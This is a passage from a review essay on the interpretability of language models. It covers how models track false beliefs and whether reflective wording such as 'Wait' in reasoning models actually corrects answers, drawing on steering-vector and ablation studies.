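| Pythia-2.8B | 100% | 92% | 0.89 |
| Falcon3-3B | 100% | 79–84% | 0.71 |

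Two of the three models barely passed, and some of their individual runs fell below 0.7. Beliefs did not stand out from the other types. Paintings may have, since directions trained on them transferred less well.

"One mechanism" may still be too strong a claim. The belief and reality routers were nearly independent. To reconcile this with the new result, the researchers suggest that contexts other than reality share a router. But when they compared "Alice believes" with "Alice used to believe" in larger models, neither router had an effect on the other's questions, even though neither context is reality. They leave open whether other pairs would separate in the same way. The models in the table have about 3 billion parameters, the size at which Qwen could not keep a belief apart from a conflicting fact in its answers. The shared directions in these models might therefore not be the ones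 that larger models use in false-belief tasks.

### Photographs that are out of date

Psychologists also test whether false-belief tasks measure something specific to minds. In a task that Deborah Zaitchik introduced in 1990, someone photographs a marble in a basket, and someone else then moves the marble to a box. The child has to say where the marble is in the photograph. The task's structure resembles that of the Sally story, but nobody has a false belief.

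Sahin's undergraduate thesis at Dartmouth College, *A Mechanistic Investigation of Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* (2026), applied this comparison between beliefs and photographs to the internals of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. Using prompts that varied the agent's belief, the state of the world and the correct answer separately, Sahin found a group of attention heads in the middle layers that tracks whether an earlier representation still matches the present situation. Intervening on these heads changed the answer whether the earlier representation was a person's belief or a photograph. A separate group in later layers retrieves the answer. Sahin concludes that the model reuses a general mechanism for detecting when a representation no longer matches reality, rather than memorising false-belief stories or using circuitry reserved for minds.

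How much this shows depends on how good a control the photograph is. The psychologist Josef Perner objected that the photograph correctly shows where the marble was, whereas Sally is wrong about where it is now. A person could answer the photograph question by recalling the earlier scene. The same objection applies to models, because heads that only detect a change since an earlier moment would respond in both cases. A signpost pointing the wrong way would be a closer comparison, since it misrepresents the present but has no mind.

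Apperly, Samson and colleagues (2007) tried to match the photograph and belief tasks more closely in *Testing the domain-specificity of a theory of mind deficit in brain-injured patients*. In their photograph task, a woman photographs the inside of two boxes, a man swaps the boxes, and the participant, who hasn't seen inside, has to use the photograph to find an object. In the belief task, the woman looks into the boxes instead, doesn't see the swap, and then points to the wrong box. In both tasks, the participant has to correct for outdated information. Among 11 patients, those with a selective difficulty on false beliefs also had difficulty with photographs, and those who passed one task passed the other. Some who failed both still passed control tasks that demanded similar memory and self-control.

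Brain imaging gives more support to the idea that people have machinery specialised for reasoning about minds. *Taking common ground into account* reports greater activity for false-belief statements than for photograph statements in several regions, including the temporo-parietal junction (an area above and behind the ear) on both sides. But *Common brain areas engaged in false belief reasoning and visual perspective taking*, which pools many imaging studies, finds that part of the left junction also responds when people work out what someone else can see. If Perner is right, the photograph comparison may also exaggerate how specialised these regions are.

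### Looking for theory-of-mind units by removing them

Some researchers have applied the brain-imaging method to language models. They compare a model's activity on false-belief and control stories, pick the units (single numbers in a layer's output) that differ most between the two, set those units to zero and test the model again.

Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, used ten false-belief and ten photograph stories to choose 1% of the units in each of 11 language models. Removing these units lowered theory-of-mind scores no more than removing random ones. Removing units chosen by comparing hard and easy arithmetic lowered scores more on all three theory-of-mind benchmarks.

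This might mean that models have no distinct machinery for beliefs, or that the method is poor at finding it. Sahin's result suggests one reason the method could fail. If a unit responds equally to a belief and a photograph, its responses cancel out in the comparison, so the method would miss it even if false-belief answers depended on it.

Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026), in *On Emergent Social World Models*, used a wider range of comparisons, with 1,400 stories about beliefs, economic games, moral judgements and what speakers mean. Across 20 models, removing the selected units lowered accuracy on theory-of-mind tasks more than removing the least responsive units did. It also lowered accuracy on pragmatics tasks, such as recognising irony. Accuracy on basic tests of grammar and inference did not reliably drop, but the drop on pragmatics was not reliably larger than the change on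 those tests. Accuracy on entity tracking, which means keeping track of where things are, fell about as much as accuracy on theory of mind. Tsvilodub and colleagues call their evidence that models share machinery between social tasks suggestive, and the entity-tracking result makes it less clear that the machinery is social.

In a study published in *npj Artificial Intelligence* in August 2025, Yuheng Wu and colleagues looked for the parameters that theory of mind depends on. According to Petrova (2025), in *Social reasoning in AI traced to an extremely small set of parameters*, they measured how sensitive a model's false-belief performance was to small changes in each parameter, then excluded the parameters that also mattered for general language modelling. Disturbing as little as 0.001% of the model's parameters, chosen this way, caused a large drop in theory-of-mind scores, while disturbing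 the same number at random had almost no effect.

The same disturbance also harmed general comprehension and made models worse at locating information in a text, which suggests that the parameters are not specific to theory of mind. They affect how the model encodes word order. Many models encode it by rotating their query and key vectors by an amount that depends on position. These models also direct much of their attention to the first token, which seems to keep the rest of the attention pattern stable. Petrova explains that the disturbance disrupted this pattern and scattered attention to irrelevant tokens such as punctuation. A model that encodes position in another way did not show the same pattern of sensitive parameters.

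The random control shows that these parameters are unusually important, but it doesn't show that they are devoted to beliefs. A model that can't find the right sentence will fail a false-belief task whatever it uses to represent minds. Denghui Zhang, one of the researchers, suggests in a Stevens Institute of Technology release that models form internal "beliefs" using built-in patterns for tracking words and their positions. That explanation relies on general-purpose machinery.

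Evidence from training supports the same conclusion, though less clearly. Rivière and colleagues found that the largest OLMo 2 model generally learned to report where an object was at the start and end of a story before it succeeded on false-belief questions, and it remained more accurate at this. We would expect this pattern if belief tracking builds on a general record of the situation. But the model was bad at identifying who had put the object in its first location, and usually named the character who moved it later. It could therefore predict where David thinks the wine is without reliably representing that David had put it there.

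### Does general machinery rule out theory of mind?

A sceptic could take all this as evidence that models have no real theory of mind. The router treats a belief much like a hypothetical, and the heads treat it like a photograph, so neither appears to contain the causal model of minds that Muchovej and colleagues require. Both could belong to a system that only records what is true according to various sources, including people.

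The usual reply is that an ability can be specific even when none of its parts are. A calculator that multiplies using circuits it also uses to add is still multiplying. Human theory of mind may also be built from general parts. *Social cognitive impairment and autism* describes a long dispute between psychologists who think humans have a dedicated, innate system for understanding mental states and others who think children build the ability from general functions such as working memory and self-control. If the second group is right, a rule that theory of mind can't be built from general machinery would mean that people don't have it either.

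This reply defeats the argument from shared parts, but it doesn't show that models combine those parts in the right way. Beliefs and photographs both store content, but they differ in how that content changes and what effects it has. If Anna watches someone repaint the cup, her belief should change, but an existing photograph of the cup should not. Her belief also determines what she does, together with her desires.

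Some behavioural evidence suggests that models handle the first difference. Steele, Wen and Han told GPT-4o-mini what a character believed about an object's colour, then told it that someone had repainted the object. When the character could see the repainting, the model gave the new colour as the character's belief in 91% of cases. When the character could not see it, the model kept the old colour in 84% of cases. A system that treated the belief as a photograph would have kept the old colour in both conditions.

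The mechanism behind this updating is still unknown, since the researchers changed only the text. Their stories also end with a colour, so they don't test whether the belief influences a predicted action. The researchers take no position on whether the states they found meet Herrmann and Levinstein's conditions for counting as beliefs. If models have anything specific to minds, it is more likely to be in how they update beliefs or use them to predict actions than in the slot or the router. One could test the use of beliefs by changing the believed location of an object inside the model, then asking what a character who wants the object will do and what one who wants to avoid it will do. If the language model has a causal model of minds, it should predict that the first character will go to the new location and the second will stay away from it.

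## Does reflection change a reasoning model's answer?

Researchers studying belief tracking had a clear behaviour to explain, which was that models correctly answer questions about what a character thinks. It is less clear what needs explaining about reflection. A reasoning model often writes something like "Wait, let me check that". If the check almost never changes the answer, there may be little error correction to explain, and the main question is why the model writes those words.

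*First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) tested eight reasoning models with 7 to 685 billion parameters. Each model wrote 3,427 solutions to problems from five mathematics benchmarks, ranging from fairly easy questions to hard competitions. Another language model marked every line that gave a candidate answer, meaning a possible final answer. Human checkers accepted 94% of the marks in a sample. Kang and colleagues counted everything after the first candidate answer as reflection, and classified each stretch between two candidates by whether and how the answer changed.

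| Earlier candidate | Next candidate | Type of reflection |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Right | Right | Confirmatory |
| Wrong | The same wrong answer | Confirmatory |
| Wrong | Right | Corrective |
| Wrong | A different wrong answer | Neither |
| Right | Wrong | Neither |

Over 90% of reflections confirmed the model's earlier answer, and in most cases under 2% corrected it. Reflection took up 16.8% to 47.8% of a model's tokens and raised its accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

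The 2% figure understates how much reflection helps, because a reflection that follows a right answer has nothing to correct. DeepSeek-R1's first answers were right 89.1% of the time and its final answers 90.6%, a net reduction in errors of about 14%. Qwen3-8B went from 81.2% to 84.7%, a net reduction of about 19%. Both models used roughly 30% of their tokens for reflection. They also reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones. Qwen3-8B gave 6.9 candidate answers per solution on the easiest benchmark and 3.7 on one of the hardest.

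Cutting reflection short lowers accuracy about as much as these figures would predict. When Kang and colleagues stopped Qwen3-8B as soon as a small detector model found a candidate answer, it used 29.9% fewer tokens and lost 3.8 points of accuracy. Liu, Shen and colleagues (2025) removed less text in *Efficient Reasoning Through Suppression of Self-Affirmation Reflections in Large Reasoning Models*. They noticed that models give the word "Wait" a lower probability when it opens a reflection that merely affirms earlier steps. Blocking the word whenever its probability was low shortened the output of five models by 8.4–18.7%, with almost no change in accuracy.

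Even so, reflective wording has some connection with the model's internal uncertainty. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained a probe to predict DeepSeek-R1's eventual answer from its internal activity partway through the chain of thought. In some solutions to general-knowledge questions, the probe's confidence was at least 90% throughout. Reconsideration, backtracking and sudden realisations made up 2.0% of the steps in those solutions and 4.5% in the rest. However, they did not consistently come just before or just after a change in the probe's prediction.

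### Why training on reflection helps

Reflection changes few answers, yet models improve when they learn from text that is full of it. To find out why, Kang and colleagues collected correct solutions in which the right answer appeared more than six times. They cut each solution at each of its first six candidate answers and had the original model write an ending for each shortened version. The resulting six training sets contained increasing amounts of reflection. Each set had 28 million tokens, so the one with the most reflection covered only about half as many problems as the one with the least.

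Researchers trained two ordinary chat models, Llama3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, on sets of solutions with different amounts of reflection. When the solutions came from Qwen3-8B, the set with the most reflection led to scores 4.05 points higher than the set with the least. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 points of this gain, and later reflection for only 0.3. With solutions from DeepSeek-R1, the gain was 3.8 points, of which later reflection contributed 1.15, so its share is not always negligible.

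Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for reaching correct answers, also improved first answers more than reflection. First answers improved by 7.7 points in a 7-billion-parameter model and 4.6 points in a 32-billion-parameter model, while the contribution of reflection grew by only 0.1 and 0.3 points. Training on examples of successful correction didn't make models better at correcting themselves either. Kang and colleagues built five training sets from the same 6,000 problems, with the share of solutions containing a correction ranging from none to all. With every training set, models followed a wrong candidate answer with a right one only 3.6–5.9% of the time.

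Reflective training therefore seems to help mainly by improving the reasoning that leads to the first answer. Kang and colleagues suggest that solutions with more reflection show the model several ways to reach the same result. Another possibility is that the model learns to check its steps before it states an answer. First answers took no more tokens after training on more reflection, which is weak evidence against this, but the model could be doing more checking and less unproductive reasoning. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations because it treats any check before the first answer as part of reaching that answer.

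### Tasks with many acceptable answers

*Illusions of reflection* (Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis, 2025) tested eight models, including o3, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on a task with strict rules but no single right answer. The models had to write new items for the Cognitive Reflection Test, which consists of trick questions with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known item, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five. A new item failed if it copied an existing one, had no tempting wrong answer, or was unclear or too complicated.

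In each of 64 sessions, a model wrote four items. For each item that failed, it explained what had gone wrong, wrote itself advice and tried again. The researchers asked for this reflection, which happened between attempts rather than within one chain of thought.

The share of valid items rose from 23.0% to 44.1%. However, the second figure keeps every item that passed the first time, so a successful retry can only raise it. If a retry merely succeeded as often as a first attempt, the share would reach

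0.23 + 0.77 × 0.23 ≈ 0.41

which is most of the way to the observed result. The calculation is rough, but it also suggests where reflection might have helped. When models had to invent items, they ended at 28.1%, below the 31% that the same calculation gives. When they could pick existing puzzles from outside the test, they ended at 60.2%, well above the calculated 49%.

Weatherhead and colleagues also asked models to replace failed items without any advice, and this worked about as well as two of the three kinds of advice. When a second attempt failed, it failed in the same way as the first 85.4% of the time, compared with the 74.7% expected if each failure type had been drawn at random from the observed mix. In one session, o4-mini acknowledged that it must not copy the test, wrongly said that a well-known lily pad puzzle was not part of it, and submitted that puzzle twice. Reasoning models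 gained no more from reflection than other models did. Language models graded the items, and human checkers agreed with them only moderately, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

### Changing an answer without writing

Most reasoning models can only extend their computation by writing more text. A latent reasoning model instead passes its internal state through the same layers repeatedly before it produces a word. *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (Cui and Ye, 2026) studies Huginn, a 3.5-billion-parameter model of this kind. Because Huginn's training allows an answer to be read after any number of passes, Cui and Ye could track its preferred option through 30 passes on 260 multiple-choice questions.

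When Huginn was asked how starfish are classified, it first ranked "fish" highest and then switched to "echinoderm". Cui and Ye counted a case as backtracking if one option ranked highest for at least three passes, and a different option later ranked highest for at least three and became the final answer. Backtracking occurred in 32% of cases, and those cases were 34% more accurate than the others. Cui and Ye conclude that revising makes the model more accurate.

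Comparing cases where Huginn backtracks with cases where it doesn't fails to show that backtracking improves accuracy, because the questions differ. Suppose that Huginn backtracks mostly on questions about facts it has learned but needs several passes to retrieve, and keeps its first choice when it hasn't learned the answer. It would be more accurate when it backtracks, but the difference would reflect which facts it has learned. To measure the effect of backtracking, we need to know how accurate the model would have been on the same questions if it had kept its first choice.

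We could partly answer this by comparing the first and final choices in each case. The final choice was right in 52% of the backtracking cases. But in Cui and Ye's breakdown of the abandoned answers, the three wrong options add up to 100%. Either the model never abandoned a right answer, or the breakdown omits the cases where it did, in which case we can't tell how much harm backtracking does.

Cui and Ye varied how plausible the wrong options were but didn't prevent the model from backtracking. One could push the model's internal state back towards the first choice whenever it starts to move away, and measure how far accuracy falls. Even a large fall wouldn't show that the model had detected a mistake, since an early preference for "fish" may just come from an unfinished computation.

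### Changes of course before the first answer

Models that reason in text can also revise their reasoning before they state an answer. If the model working out 17 × 24 had corrected 78 to 68 before it gave any total, its first candidate answer would have been right, and Kang and colleagues' method would have recorded no correction. *Revisiting Anthropomorphic Reflection Markers in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) avoids this problem by classifying reflection during the reasoning separately from reflection after the final answer.

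These earlier corrections can have different triggers. In an example from *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026), a model calculates a length, gets a negative number and writes "Wait, negative length?" The paper calls such corrections reactive because the failure is visible in the text. Proactive corrections come when nothing has visibly gone wrong, and the paper found them only in reasoning models.

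Models may also be better at correcting errors during their first solution than in later ones. In *FoE*, Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2026) inserted remarks into Qwen3-8B's chain of thought that pointed to an early error. During its first solution, the model properly fixed the error 67.1% of the time. In later solutions, it usually changed the wording but kept the faulty logic (64.2%) or refused to correct anything (31.1%). Because the remarks pointed to the error, this tests whether a model can repair a mistake more than whether it can find one.

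Spontaneous changes of strategy have been linked to less accurate answers. *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) examined more than a million chains of thought, mostly from small models, and found such changes in about 6.3% of them. On mathematics problems, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model was right 14.4% of the time when it changed strategy and 32.7% of the time when it did not.

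This is the opposite of what Cui and Ye found, but the groups being compared may differ in other ways. For example, models may change strategy mostly on problems they find hard. When d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro controlled for the problem, the gap shrank from 18 points to about 8. The remaining gap could still be due to models switching when a solution is already going badly.

They then ran the Qwen model a second time with an added instruction to reconsider, and its accuracy on the mathematics problems rose from 32.2% to 40.6%. Lucky retries can't explain this gain as they could in Weatherhead and colleagues' experiment, because here the second answer replaced the first even when the first was right. The second run corrected 50,574 wrong answers and made 23,500 right answers wrong. Telling a model to reconsider can therefore improve its answers, even if it rarely benefits from reconsidering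 unprompted.

### Reasoning models from 2026

Newer models show much the same pattern, though some correct themselves more often. *AhaPro* (Guo, Qin and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models on 400 rebus puzzles, which encode a word or phrase in pictures and the arrangement of characters. The table shows percentage results for five of the models.

| Model | First answer right | Final answer right | Wrong first answers corrected | Right first answers spoiled |
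| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 50.0 | 58.4 | 22.8 | 5.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4.5 | 15.9 | 11.9 | 0.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 52.5 | 55.3 | 11.8 | 5.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 14.6 | 19.4 | 6.5 | 5.4 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 42.2 | 42.8 | 4.0 | 4.1 |

All eleven models ended with more right answers than they started with, but none corrected more than 22.8% of its wrong first answers. The figures cover only puzzles where the visible reasoning contained both a first and a final answer. GPT-5.6 Sol's visible reasoning averaged about 105 characters per puzzle, so its row gives little evidence of how it solves the puzzles.

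Many errors remained even though a better interpretation had appeared in the model's reasoning. Depending on the model, between 7.7% and 60.2% of these better interpretations did not last. To test whether earlier text made errors harder to correct, Guo and colleagues took cases in which a Qwen model had flagged a conflict in its reasoning but still had a wrong candidate answer. They deleted the earlier reasoning, kept a summary of the evidence and the conflict, and let the model continue. Qwen 3.8 Max then kept the wrong answer much less often, in 9.1% of cases compared with 47.7% when the earlier reasoning was left in place. But it reached the right answer only slightly more often, in 15.9% of cases compared with 11.4%.

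*TuringSpace* (Ding, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) examined 293 failed attempts by Kimi K3 and two Qwen 3.8 models at spatial puzzles solved by clicking and dragging. In 68% of the attempts, the decisive wrong belief appeared within the first two steps. The models questioned that belief in 89.4% of the attempts but gave it up in only 7.5%, so a model can doubt the belief behind its failure and still not act on that doubt. Because the sample leaves out successful attempts, it can't show how often doubt leads to a correction.

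Doubting the wrong step can be just as unproductive. *When Does In-Context Search Help?* (2026) proves this for a simplified model of reasoning, in which reflection attributes a failure to a step and makes that step less likely on the next attempt. If a solution has n steps and reflection attributes failures only to steps in the second half, the chance of choosing a correct first step can stay the same through 2^(n/2) failed attempts, or about a million for a 40-step solution.

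## What inside a model starts a reflection?

Reflection seldom corrects an answer, but a reasoning model is far more likely to write "Wait" at some points in its chain of thought than at others. Many researchers use steering vectors to look for what differs inside the model between those points.

### How to make a backtracking vector

Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, studied the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. Its developers used a method called distillation, training the base model Llama-3.1-8B to imitate chains of thought written by the much larger DeepSeek-R1.

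1. Have the reasoning model write out its reasoning on 300 problems.
2. Have another language model, GPT-4o, mark the sentences in which it backtracks.
3. Run a model over this text and record the residual stream at one layer, at tokens a fixed distance before each backtrack.
4. Average these records and subtract the average over the text in general.

As a formula,

v = (mean activity shortly before backtracking) − (mean activity overall)

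They steered the model by adding a multiple of v to its residual stream while it wrote, and counted how many of its words were "wait" or "hmm".

The best vector came from layer 10 of 32, at positions 8 to 13 tokens before the backtrack, usually near the start of the preceding sentence. It worked better than a vector taken from the backtrack itself. The timing matters because a vector taken at "Wait" might encode little more than the word.

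Either model can process the text in step 3. A vector computed from the base model's activity worked about as well in the reasoning model as the reasoning model's own vector. The two vectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.74, where 1 means the same direction and random directions in a space this large would score close to 0. However, neither vector made the base model backtrack. Ward and colleagues infer that the base model already represented something relevant, and that further training made the reasoning model backtrack in response to it.

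It is unclear what the direction represents. Both models were given the reasoning model's text, so it may be a property of that text, such as a claim that the next sentence is likely to question. The direction doesn't simply raise the probability of "wait". When Ward and colleagues converted the base model's layer-10 vector directly into token scores, the scores did not favour "wait" or "but". Vectors from later layers did favour these words but were less effective for steering.

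### Levers and mechanisms

This direction is active almost everywhere in the text. A signal the model itself used to backtrack should be active shortly before a backtrack and mostly quiet elsewhere. Ward and colleagues found that the direction can be active with no backtrack following, and that the model can backtrack without it, so it is a poor probe for backtracking. The model must also be pushed moderately far along the direction before there is any effect, which led them to suggest that the model combines several signals of this kind. In *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns*, Troitskii, Pal and colleagues (2025) found many features in the same model that raise or lower the probability of "wait".

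Random noise is a further problem. The vector had a much larger effect than noise of any kind that Ward and colleagues tried, but adding noise also made the model write "Wait" more often, in text that still seemed coherent. Counting words is an imperfect measure too. Without steering, GPT-4o agreed that 63% of the sentences picked out by keyword were backtracking, but under the strongest steering it agreed on only 48%. Some of the extra "waits" may therefore be empty. (The researchers' own reading was more favourable, at about 83%.)

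Adding the backtracking vector may start backtracking in a way the model doesn't normally use, much as a smoke alarm's test button sounds the alarm without detecting smoke. To show that the vector is part of the normal mechanism, we would need to see activation along this direction change before ordinary backtracks, find that removing the direction prevents them, and learn what sets the activation. Ward and colleagues added the direction but did not remove it, so their evidence is weaker than the evidence for the belief and reality routers.

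The effect of noise may have a simple explanation. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked Llama-3.3-70B ordinary questions while steering its activity towards an unrelated concept. In one case, the model began explaining probability in terms of standing, sitting and lying down, then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and started again. It restarted in 7.4% of steered responses and in none of 7,892 responses without steering.

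The model could have been reacting to the disturbance inside it or to the strange text it had written. To tell these apart, McKenzie and colleagues gave an unsteered model an off-topic opening. It restarted 7–13.5% of the time, compared with 2–3% for the steered model in the same test, so the text alone was enough to trigger a restart. In Ward and colleagues' experiment, noise might likewise have made the model write something slightly odd, which it then questioned.

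McKenzie and colleagues also identified 26 features whose activity depends on whether a response fits its question, and set them to zero. This reduced restarts from 7.4% to 5.5% of responses, while setting random features to zero caused no reduction. The 26 features therefore contribute to restarts, but about three quarters of the restarts still occurred without them.

### Making a model reflect less

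A way to control reflection can still be useful. *ReflCtrl* (Yan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) split chains of thought into steps at the blank lines and used phrases such as "Let me check" to identify the reflective steps. For the attention and feed-forward outputs of each layer, it computed a reflection direction: the mean activity at the first token of reflective steps minus the mean at the first token of other steps. It then subtracted a multiple of this direction at the start of every new step; steering at every token had damaged the text.

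The table shows the results at their strongest setting, on the school-level problems of GSM8K and the harder MATH-500.

| Model | Benchmark | Reasoning tokens saved | Change in accuracy, in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | GSM8K | 43.2% | −0.08 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | MATH-500 | 32.2% | −2.22 |
| QwQ-32B | GSM8K | 32.4% | −0.14 |
| QwQ-32B | MATH-500 | 20.9% | −0.34 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | GSM8K | 48.5% | −1.75 |
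| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | MATH-500 | 31.6% | −3.84 |

The 43.2% saving emphasised in the paper is the largest that reduced accuracy by less than one point. The losses were uneven. The Llama model's accuracy fell from 60.0% to 53.2% on MATH-500 problems that it usually but not reliably solved. It stayed at about 12% on the hardest problems, probably because reflection rarely helped there.

Steering the opposite way nearly tripled the number of tokens the Qwen model used on GSM8K and slightly lowered its accuracy. The steering direction seems to control how often a model reflects, mostly regardless of whether there is anything to correct.

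Other reflection directions may be even less specific. In *Unveiling the Latent Directions of Reflection in Large Language Models*, Chang, Lee and Wu (2025) gave two small models problems with deliberately flawed working, followed by a single word or symbol. The table shows how often the models then reached the right answer.

| Added at the end | Qwen2.5-3B | Gemma 3 4B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Wait", "Alternatively" or "Check" | 39.7% | 58.6% |
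| A neutral symbol | 29.5% | 33.5% |
| "Answer", "Result" or "Output" | 5.1% | 14.7% |

The paper computes steering vectors from the differences in activity between these conditions. Steering towards reflection raised accuracy, but by less than adding a word like "Wait" did. Steering away from reflection had a larger effect, so the paper concludes that reflection is easier to suppress than to induce.

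But "Answer" also prompts a model to stop working on the problem, so the vector might mainly separate answering now from carrying on. Chang and colleagues searched for other words with a similar effect on the model's activity, and their results support this reading. In Qwen, the closest matches included "Verify" and "However", but also "Then" and "Meanwhile". Although "Then" only prompts the model to continue, the model was right 46.2% of the time after it, compared with 36.0% after "Wait". The experiment also used planted errors, so it doesn't test whether a model detects its own.

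Du, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *From Latent Signals to Reflection Behavior*, traced the path to "Wait" through the layers of two reasoning models. They converted the activity at each layer into token scores, as if it were the last layer. In a 28-layer model, they found this order:

| Layers | What the activity encodes |
| --- | --- |
| 8–15 | How much to think, with words such as "detailed" and "concise" |
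| 16–21 | A choice between turning words such as "but" and concluding words such as "so" |
| 22–27 | A rising probability of "Wait" and similar words |

The first row comes from comparing prompts that asked for detailed or concise reasoning. Pushing the early layers towards "detailed" favoured "but" over "so" in the middle layers and made "Wait" more likely in the last ones. Du and colleagues describe this as a causal chain. Their experiments show that the early layers affect both later sets of layers, but showing that the effect on the last layers passes through the middle ones would require holding the middle ones fixed. A general preference for detail also can't explain why a model writes "Wait" after one sentence and not after the next.

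### Uncertainty as a trigger

Yan and colleagues propose that a model reflects when it is uncertain. They trained a classifier on activity along the reflection direction to predict whether the model's answer was correct. Its score is the chance that it ranks a random correct answer above a random wrong one, so guessing scores 0.5. The classifier scored 0.85 for the Qwen model, 0.77 for the Llama model and 0.56 for QwQ-32B.

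This is weak evidence about what starts a reflection, because Yan and colleagues took the readings at the end of the chain of thought, after all reflection had ended. The activity could be a result of how the reasoning went. Their second test avoids this timing problem by measuring entropy before reflections begin. Entropy is high when a model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens. In the Llama model, it averaged 0.73 in steps just before a reflection and 0.60 in other steps. But the two groups overlapped heavily, and a difficult passage could raise both entropy and the chance of reflection without one causing the other.

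Mallappa (2026) found in *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?* that a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model's confidence about the next token drops sharply at words like "Wait" and recovers over about 50 tokens. The drop has the same shape whether the reasoning ends in a right or wrong answer. Low confidence about the next word doesn't necessarily mean low confidence in the answer, because a model that is confident in its answer may still have several good ways to begin the next sentence, possibly including "Wait".

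Some reflections are hard to attribute to uncertainty about the answer. *Oops, Wait* (2026) compares where each "wait" appears with the point where the probability of the answer jumps. The word tends to introduce a new idea or a change of approach before the jump, and a double-check of something the model already favours after it. Uncertainty could explain the first use better than the second. Most reflections after a first answer only confirm that answer.

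Researchers could test whether uncertainty causes reflection by changing a model's uncertainty and checking whether reflection follows. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) provides causal evidence that confidence affects a simpler decision, whether to answer a factual question or abstain. It leaves open whether reasoning models use confidence to trigger error correction. *Nudgeability* (2026) reports that reasoning models follow sentences of confidence or doubt inserted into their reasoning. Since the experimenter supplied those sentences, their effect can't show that the models estimated their own uncertainty.

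A better experiment would lower a model's internal confidence in one step while leaving the text unchanged. If "Wait" then became more likely than after a random internal change of the same size, uncertainty would be a cause. The comparison is essential because noise alone could make "Wait" more likely. Uncertainty is a plausible trigger for some reflections, but the evidence that it starts them is correlational.

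### A check with a known trigger

In one narrow task, researchers have found parts of the network that control whether a model tries again. In *The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model*, Lee, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to reach a target number by combining a given set of numbers with arithmetic. Given 20, 14 and 40 and a target of 28, the model tries one combination after another, labels each failure "(not 28)", and stops at 40 × 14 / 20, which it labels "(this works)".

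The target is in the prompt, so the model could check an attempt by looking back at the target. Lee and colleagues found that 33 of the model's 576 attention heads directed at least 10% of their attention to the target when the model reached a correct result. When they disabled these heads, the model rejected correct solutions and kept searching. Disabling three of these heads had nearly the same effect, while disabling random heads did not.

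Some feed-forward components promote words such as "success". Disabling the three heads greatly reduced the activity of these components. Disabling only the components lowered the model's confidence in a correct solution, but the model usually still accepted it.

This is closer to a mechanism than a steering vector, because it connects an identifiable comparison to the decision to continue. It is still incomplete, since intervening on other small sets of heads could also disable the check. The model also labels every attempt, so the heads help explain the verdict but not why the model checks at all. Similar interventions on a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model usually made it reject a correct solution at first, then write "Wait" and accept it, so that model apparently has another way to catch the mistake. Most reasoning problems don't state the answer in the prompt, so a model would need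 something else to compare its work with.

### What training adds

Lee and colleagues also showed the base model examples of the task, and disabling the 33 heads then had a similar effect. Disabling only the three heads worked less well. Lee and colleagues suggest that training strengthened a check the base model already had.

Many researchers now hold a general version of this idea. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) concludes that base models already have the abilities behind reasoning, and that reinforcement learning teaches them when to use them. It draws partly on an early version of *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2025). The revised version of that paper finds that whether this conclusion holds depends on how developers trained the reasoning model.

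Venhoff and colleagues tried to rebuild reasoning models from their base models. They sorted each reasoning model's sentences into 5–15 kinds of step, and trained a vector for each kind that would produce it in the base model. The base model then wrote the solution. Wherever the reasoning model would have chosen a different next token, its internal activity determined which vector to add. They scored this hybrid by

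gap recovered = (hybrid − base) ÷ (reasoning model − base)

where each term is an accuracy. These are some of the results on GSM8K.

| Base model | Training of the reasoning model | Base | Hybrid | Reasoning model | Gap recovered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Reinforcement learning | 71.5% | 90.7% | 93.4% | 88% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Reinforcement learning | 69.5% | 95.5% | 97.2% | 94% |
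| Qwen2.5-32B | Distillation | 69.4% | 78.4% | 97.6% | 32% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Distillation | 45.6% | 44.0% | 94.3% | −3% |

Across three mathematics benchmarks, the hybrids recovered about 76% of the gap for models trained by reinforcement learning and 11% for distilled ones. For two of the models trained by reinforcement learning, replacing the vectors with random directions made the hybrid worse than the base model. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mostly teaches a model when to use reasoning steps, while distillation also changes the steps themselves. They acknowledge that their vectors may instead have failed to capture what the distilled models do.

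The last row of the table covers the pair of models that Ward and colleagues studied. If Venhoff and colleagues are right, the base model in that pair already had the direction, but distillation created the response to it. This would explain why neither backtracking vector worked in the base model.

Even the successful hybrids don't explain what triggers a reflection. They use the reasoning model at every token to determine when to steer and which vector to use, so whatever determines when to backtrack is still inside the reasoning model.

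## Why has no single internal feature been found that stands for reasoning?

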